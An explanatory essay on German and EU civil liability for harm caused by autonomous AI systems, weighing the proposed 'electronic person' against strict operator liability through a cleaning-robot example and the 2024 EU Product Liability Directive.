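An AI system can cause harm that no human foresaw, even when everyone involved was careful. Suppose a cleaning robot in a shopping centre learns its routes from experience. It swerves away from a reflection in a shop window and knocks a passer-by down some steps. Treatment and lost earnings cost the victim €50,000. The centre had bought a reputable machine, installed every update and trained its staff.

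Under section 823(1) BGB, the victim has to prove that somebody was at fault. Forster and Rieder (2021) point out in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* that this is difficult because the user of an autonomous machine has no control over its decisions, so it is hard to say what the user did wrong. The programmers, too, may have met the standards of their trade. German lawyers call it a *Verantwortungslücke*, or responsibility gap, when a machine has done harm and no person is liable.

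One proposal for closing the gap is the electronic person, or e-person. The robot itself would hold rights and duties, and the victim would sue the robot.

### The Parliament's suggestion and Teubner's theory

In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested a special legal status for robots that would make at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones electronic persons. This was a resolution addressed to the European Commission and changed no law, but it brought an academic idea into politics, as Hawighorst (2026) recounts in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*. A robot has no income of its own, so the money for damages has to come from elsewhere. The usual suggestions are compulsory insurance or a fund that the producer and the operator pay into.

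In a 2018 article on "digital legal subjects", the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner argued for a more limited proposal, partial legal capacity, which would give software agents only the legal abilities they need as assistants. An agent would qualify if it acts towards goals, communicates with its surroundings and decides under uncertainty. Simple automated machines can meet the first two conditions, so the third mainly determines which agents qualify. According to Forster and Rieder, a robot decides under uncertainty if its developer can neither reconstruct why it chose one option over another nor predict what it will choose next time.

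Teubner's agents would mostly not be liable themselves. If the shopping centre hired a cleaning firm and the firm's robot smashed a display case, a careful firm might well avoid contractual damages by showing that it was not responsible. Section 278 BGB makes a debtor liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform a contract, but a robot is not a person. Teubner would treat the robot as such a helper, so the firm would pay for its mistake as it would for an employee's. Similarly, a program that concludes contracts would act as its user's representative, and the contracts would bind the user.

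The sociologist Alfons Bora supports this. In *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (Bora 2019), he describes how responsibility can't be assigned to the programmer, the program or the operator when each has met every duty of care that applies to them. Attributing the decision to the software gives the law a starting point. But Bora calls himself an interested spectator of the legal debate and lets lawyers decide who should bear the liability risk.

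### Riehm's two texts

Riehm discussed the subject with Stanislaus Meier in "Künstliche Intelligenz im Zivilrecht" ("Artificial Intelligence in Private Law"). The paper is part of the proceedings of a 2018 conference in Munich and is the first chapter in *DGRI Jahrbuch 2018* (Fischer, Hoppen and Wimmers 2019), the yearbook of the German Society for Law and Informatics. In 2020 Riehm published an article on the subject in the journal *Recht Digital*, usually cited as "Nein zur ePerson!" ("No to the E-Person!").

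Both texts are behind paywalls, and the works that cite them reveal more about Riehm's conclusion than about his reasons. Linardatos (2021) defends a form of e-person in his habilitation, *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*, and cites Riehm's article as a clear plea for the law to take steps to prevent such a status altogether. This goes further than doubting that an e-person is needed. Linardatos also lists the chapter with Meier among the works that discuss a legal status for AI, while Forster and Rieder cite it only for the point that AI has no agreed definition. None of these citations covers what Riehm would change in the law instead.

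People use the word AI for anything from a spam filter to a humanoid robot. This lack of a definition is already a difficulty for the e-person, because a statute would have to specify which systems qualify. Hawighorst finds the definition in the EU's AI Act of little help, since ordinary software also runs to some degree without human involvement.

Riehm's analysis of the electronic door lock suggests his approach, since he holds the landlord responsible, not the software. But a person had set the lock's conditions in advance, while nobody had chosen what the cleaning robot did. Riehm could therefore have held the landlord responsible and still hesitated to reach a similar result for the robot.

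### The case against an e-person

The following argument comes from the wider German debate, and Riehm may have put it differently. It starts from the claim that people and companies are already liable for much of the harm AI systems cause, and that legislators can extend this liability where it is insufficient.

Contract law needs the least change. Even Linardatos, who defends the e-person, would apply section 278 by analogy to what he calls helper machines, without making them legal persons. The cleaning firm would then be liable for the smashed display case, so contractual liability is a weak reason for introducing the e-person.

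The passer-by has no contract with anybody, so any claim must be in tort. An operator is liable if it carelessly fails to choose, maintain or supervise its equipment properly. This rule covers a centre that ignored warnings about the robot, but not the careful centre in the example. Under section 833 BGB, the keeper of a pet dog would be liable even without fault, and a robot that learns and moves about on its own seems rather similar. However, as Forster and Rieder note, the German courts have long refused to extend strict liability by analogy because it is exceptional.

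That leaves the manufacturer. Germany's Product Liability Act of 1989 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but several obstacles stand in the victim's way:

- Legal writers disagree about whether software supplied on its own is a "product" at all, since the Act was written with physical objects in mind.
- If the robot's body, navigation software and map data come from three companies, the victim may be unable to show whose part failed.
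- A producer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale.
- The Act imposes no strict duty to watch a product after sale and to fix it, although a learning system may go wrong only then.

A gap therefore remains where the operator was careful and the victim cannot prove a defect. The legislature could close it by making operators strictly liable. Linardatos also proposes this, as a fallback for technologies that no special statute covers. His main reason is that strict liability makes companies consider how much they use a technology. A company that runs a hundred robots with perfect care will cause about ten times as many unavoidable accidents as a company that runs ten. Neither pays for these accidents under fault-based liability, so neither has a reason to ask whether it needs so many robots,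 whereas strict liability would make each pay for the accidents its robots cause. In October 2020, the European Parliament took a similar approach in a draft regulation that made strict liability depend on the system's risk.

The other half of the argument is that an e-person would make matters worse. A review of Meik Thöne's book on autonomous systems, *Thöne, Meik, Autonome Systeme und deliktische Haftung*, finds two objections compelling: an e-person without assets is useless as a defendant, and users and manufacturers could use it to avoid liability, which would weaken their incentive to prevent harm. The reviewer recalls the deodand of old English law, under which the object that had caused harm could be turned into money. In the nineteenth century, strict liability combined with insurance replaced it.

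Forster and Rieder describe an even older case, in which landowners in ancient Asia Minor successfully sued a river that had flooded their fields. The fine came out of the ferry fares, so the passengers paid it. Anyone who proposes suing a robot must likewise say which people will supply the money, which raises the question of why the victim should not sue those people directly.

### A harm of €50,000

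Suppose the cleaning robot is an e-person with €20,000 of its own. The table compares what the passer-by receives under different rules, ignoring legal costs and assuming the insurance covers the whole loss.

| Rule | Who pays | Victim receives | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator liable only for fault, and was careful | Nobody | €0 | €50,000 |
| Only the e-person liable, with €20,000 | E-person | €20,000 | €30,000 |
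| Only the e-person liable, with full insurance | E-person's insurer | €50,000 | €0 |
| Operator strictly liable, with full insurance | Operator's insurer | €50,000 | €0 |

The e-person is better for the victim than the present liability gap but worse than a liable, insured operator. If the e-person is also fully insured, the victim does equally well under either arrangement. Compensation thus depends on the money available, and legal status alone adds none. An underfunded e-person also gives later victims less protection, since the €20,000 would already be gone when a second victim made a claim.

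The e-person also weakens the operator's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a better sensor costs €3,000 and would remove a 10% risk of this €50,000 accident. The sensor is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of €5,000. But if the operator can lose only the €20,000 it put into the e-person, the sensor saves it an expected €2,000, so it has no financial reason to buy it. An operator liable for the full €50,000 would buy the sensor. Under strict liability, insurance weakens this incentive unless the insurer charges less for robots with the better sensor.

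The example assumes that the operator is not liable alongside the e-person. If the victim can claim the missing €30,000 from the operator, the shortfall and the bad incentive both disappear. So the objection is strong against an e-person that replaces human liability, but much weaker against one that adds to it.

### What defenders of legal capacity reply

Linardatos means the added kind of e-person. He rules out individuals using it to shield themselves from liability, and discusses minimum capital and insurance as sources of money. An e-person would need state permission and an entry in a register, and getting one would have to cost something. He also drafts the statutory text.

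His argument for the e-person is that it makes claims simpler for the victim. The robot in the shopping centre might depend on a manufacturer, a software company, a map service and a cleaning firm, each blaming the others. With an e-person, the victim can sue one defendant without finding out which company made the mistake. The companies all pay into the robot's fund, and software could calculate their shares. Linardatos compares this to the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm, in which people set up a company because separate bargains with everyone involved would cost too much.

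This is a good answer to the objection that an e-person is worthless as a defendant. It is less clear that an e-person is needed, since a strictly liable operator is also a single defendant and can recover from the manufacturer afterwards. Linardatos considers another alternative, joint and several liability, where the victim can claim the full sum from any of the companies, which then divide it among themselves.

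The e-person would be more useful where there is no obvious operator, such as when trading programs from several firms react to one another and cause a loss that none would have caused alone. In contract law, Linardatos sees a possible use for it mainly in such closely linked networks. But in these cases it may also be hardest to tell where one AI system ends and the next begins. Forster and Rieder report the concern that some systems cannot be located at all, and that a register would not easily solve this.

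Defenders have a more convincing reply to the claim that only humans can be legal persons. Companies and foundations already have legal capacity, and a foundation has no members, only assets and a purpose. Linardatos cites Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a nineteenth-century jurist who accepted that the state could create artificial bearers of rights. Opponents like to cite Savigny too, because he regarded humans as the only natural ones. Forster and Rieder conclude that Germany's constitution, despite its emphasis on human dignity, does not forbid an e-person, though they want the law to preserve the boundary between humans and machines. The dispute is therefore about whether a legislature should use its power to create e-persons.

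The €20,000 illustration also does little to refute Teubner, because his software agent serves mainly to pass liability on to its user. Auer raises a separate objection in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019) that does apply to him. She argues that the law can hold someone responsible without creating a new legal person, just as product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form. She adds that the threat of damages cannot influence software, and that its makers could simply program it to avoid the forbidden act. Auer also denies that every liability gap needs closing, because most accidents happen without anyone's wrongdoing and the law leaves the loss with the victim. Unlike those who reject the e-person in favour of strict liability, she agrees with Teubner that digital systems did not need a special strict liability in 2019.

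In a Tübingen dissertation, Hawighorst looks for a position between those who see great opportunities in the e-person and those who fear for the primacy of humans. Hawighorst treats legal personality as something the legislature assigns, and examines at length whether cultural traditions, moral values or practical interests could justify assigning it to AI. The dissertation outlines a narrow, hypothetical status. Only autonomous systems that deal with outsiders would be candidates, and each would need a human representative and assets to cover its liabilities. Hawighorst sees no need for rights that protect a machine from suffering or death, and no great danger of abuse. Critics are less optimistic about abuse, and expect manufacturers to use e-persons to avoid liability. Both views can be right, because the danger depends on how much money the law requires and whether the people behind the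 machine remain liable.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has so far extended companies' liability rather than creating an e-person. This agrees with Riehm's conclusion, but it is not evidence that he influenced the legislation.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The company that wrote the cleaning robot's navigation software could therefore be liable in the same way as the maker of a faulty brake. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise later from updates, or from missing security updates, as long as these are within its control.

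The directive also helps victims with proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the victim presents a plausible claim. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. This addresses the problem of the robot with parts from several companies, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

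Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date, so robots already on sale remain under the old rules. Germany's Ministry of Justice published a draft of a new Product Liability Act in September 2025.

The directive does not make the shopping centre liable, because it is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. It also still requires a defect. If the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect and the centre was careful, the passer-by still bears the €50,000 loss.

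In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims with fault-based claims, including claims against operators. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's behaviour. It would not have introduced strict liability for operators. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a victim who sues the operator of a cleaning robot in Germany still has to prove fault under section 823(1) BGB.
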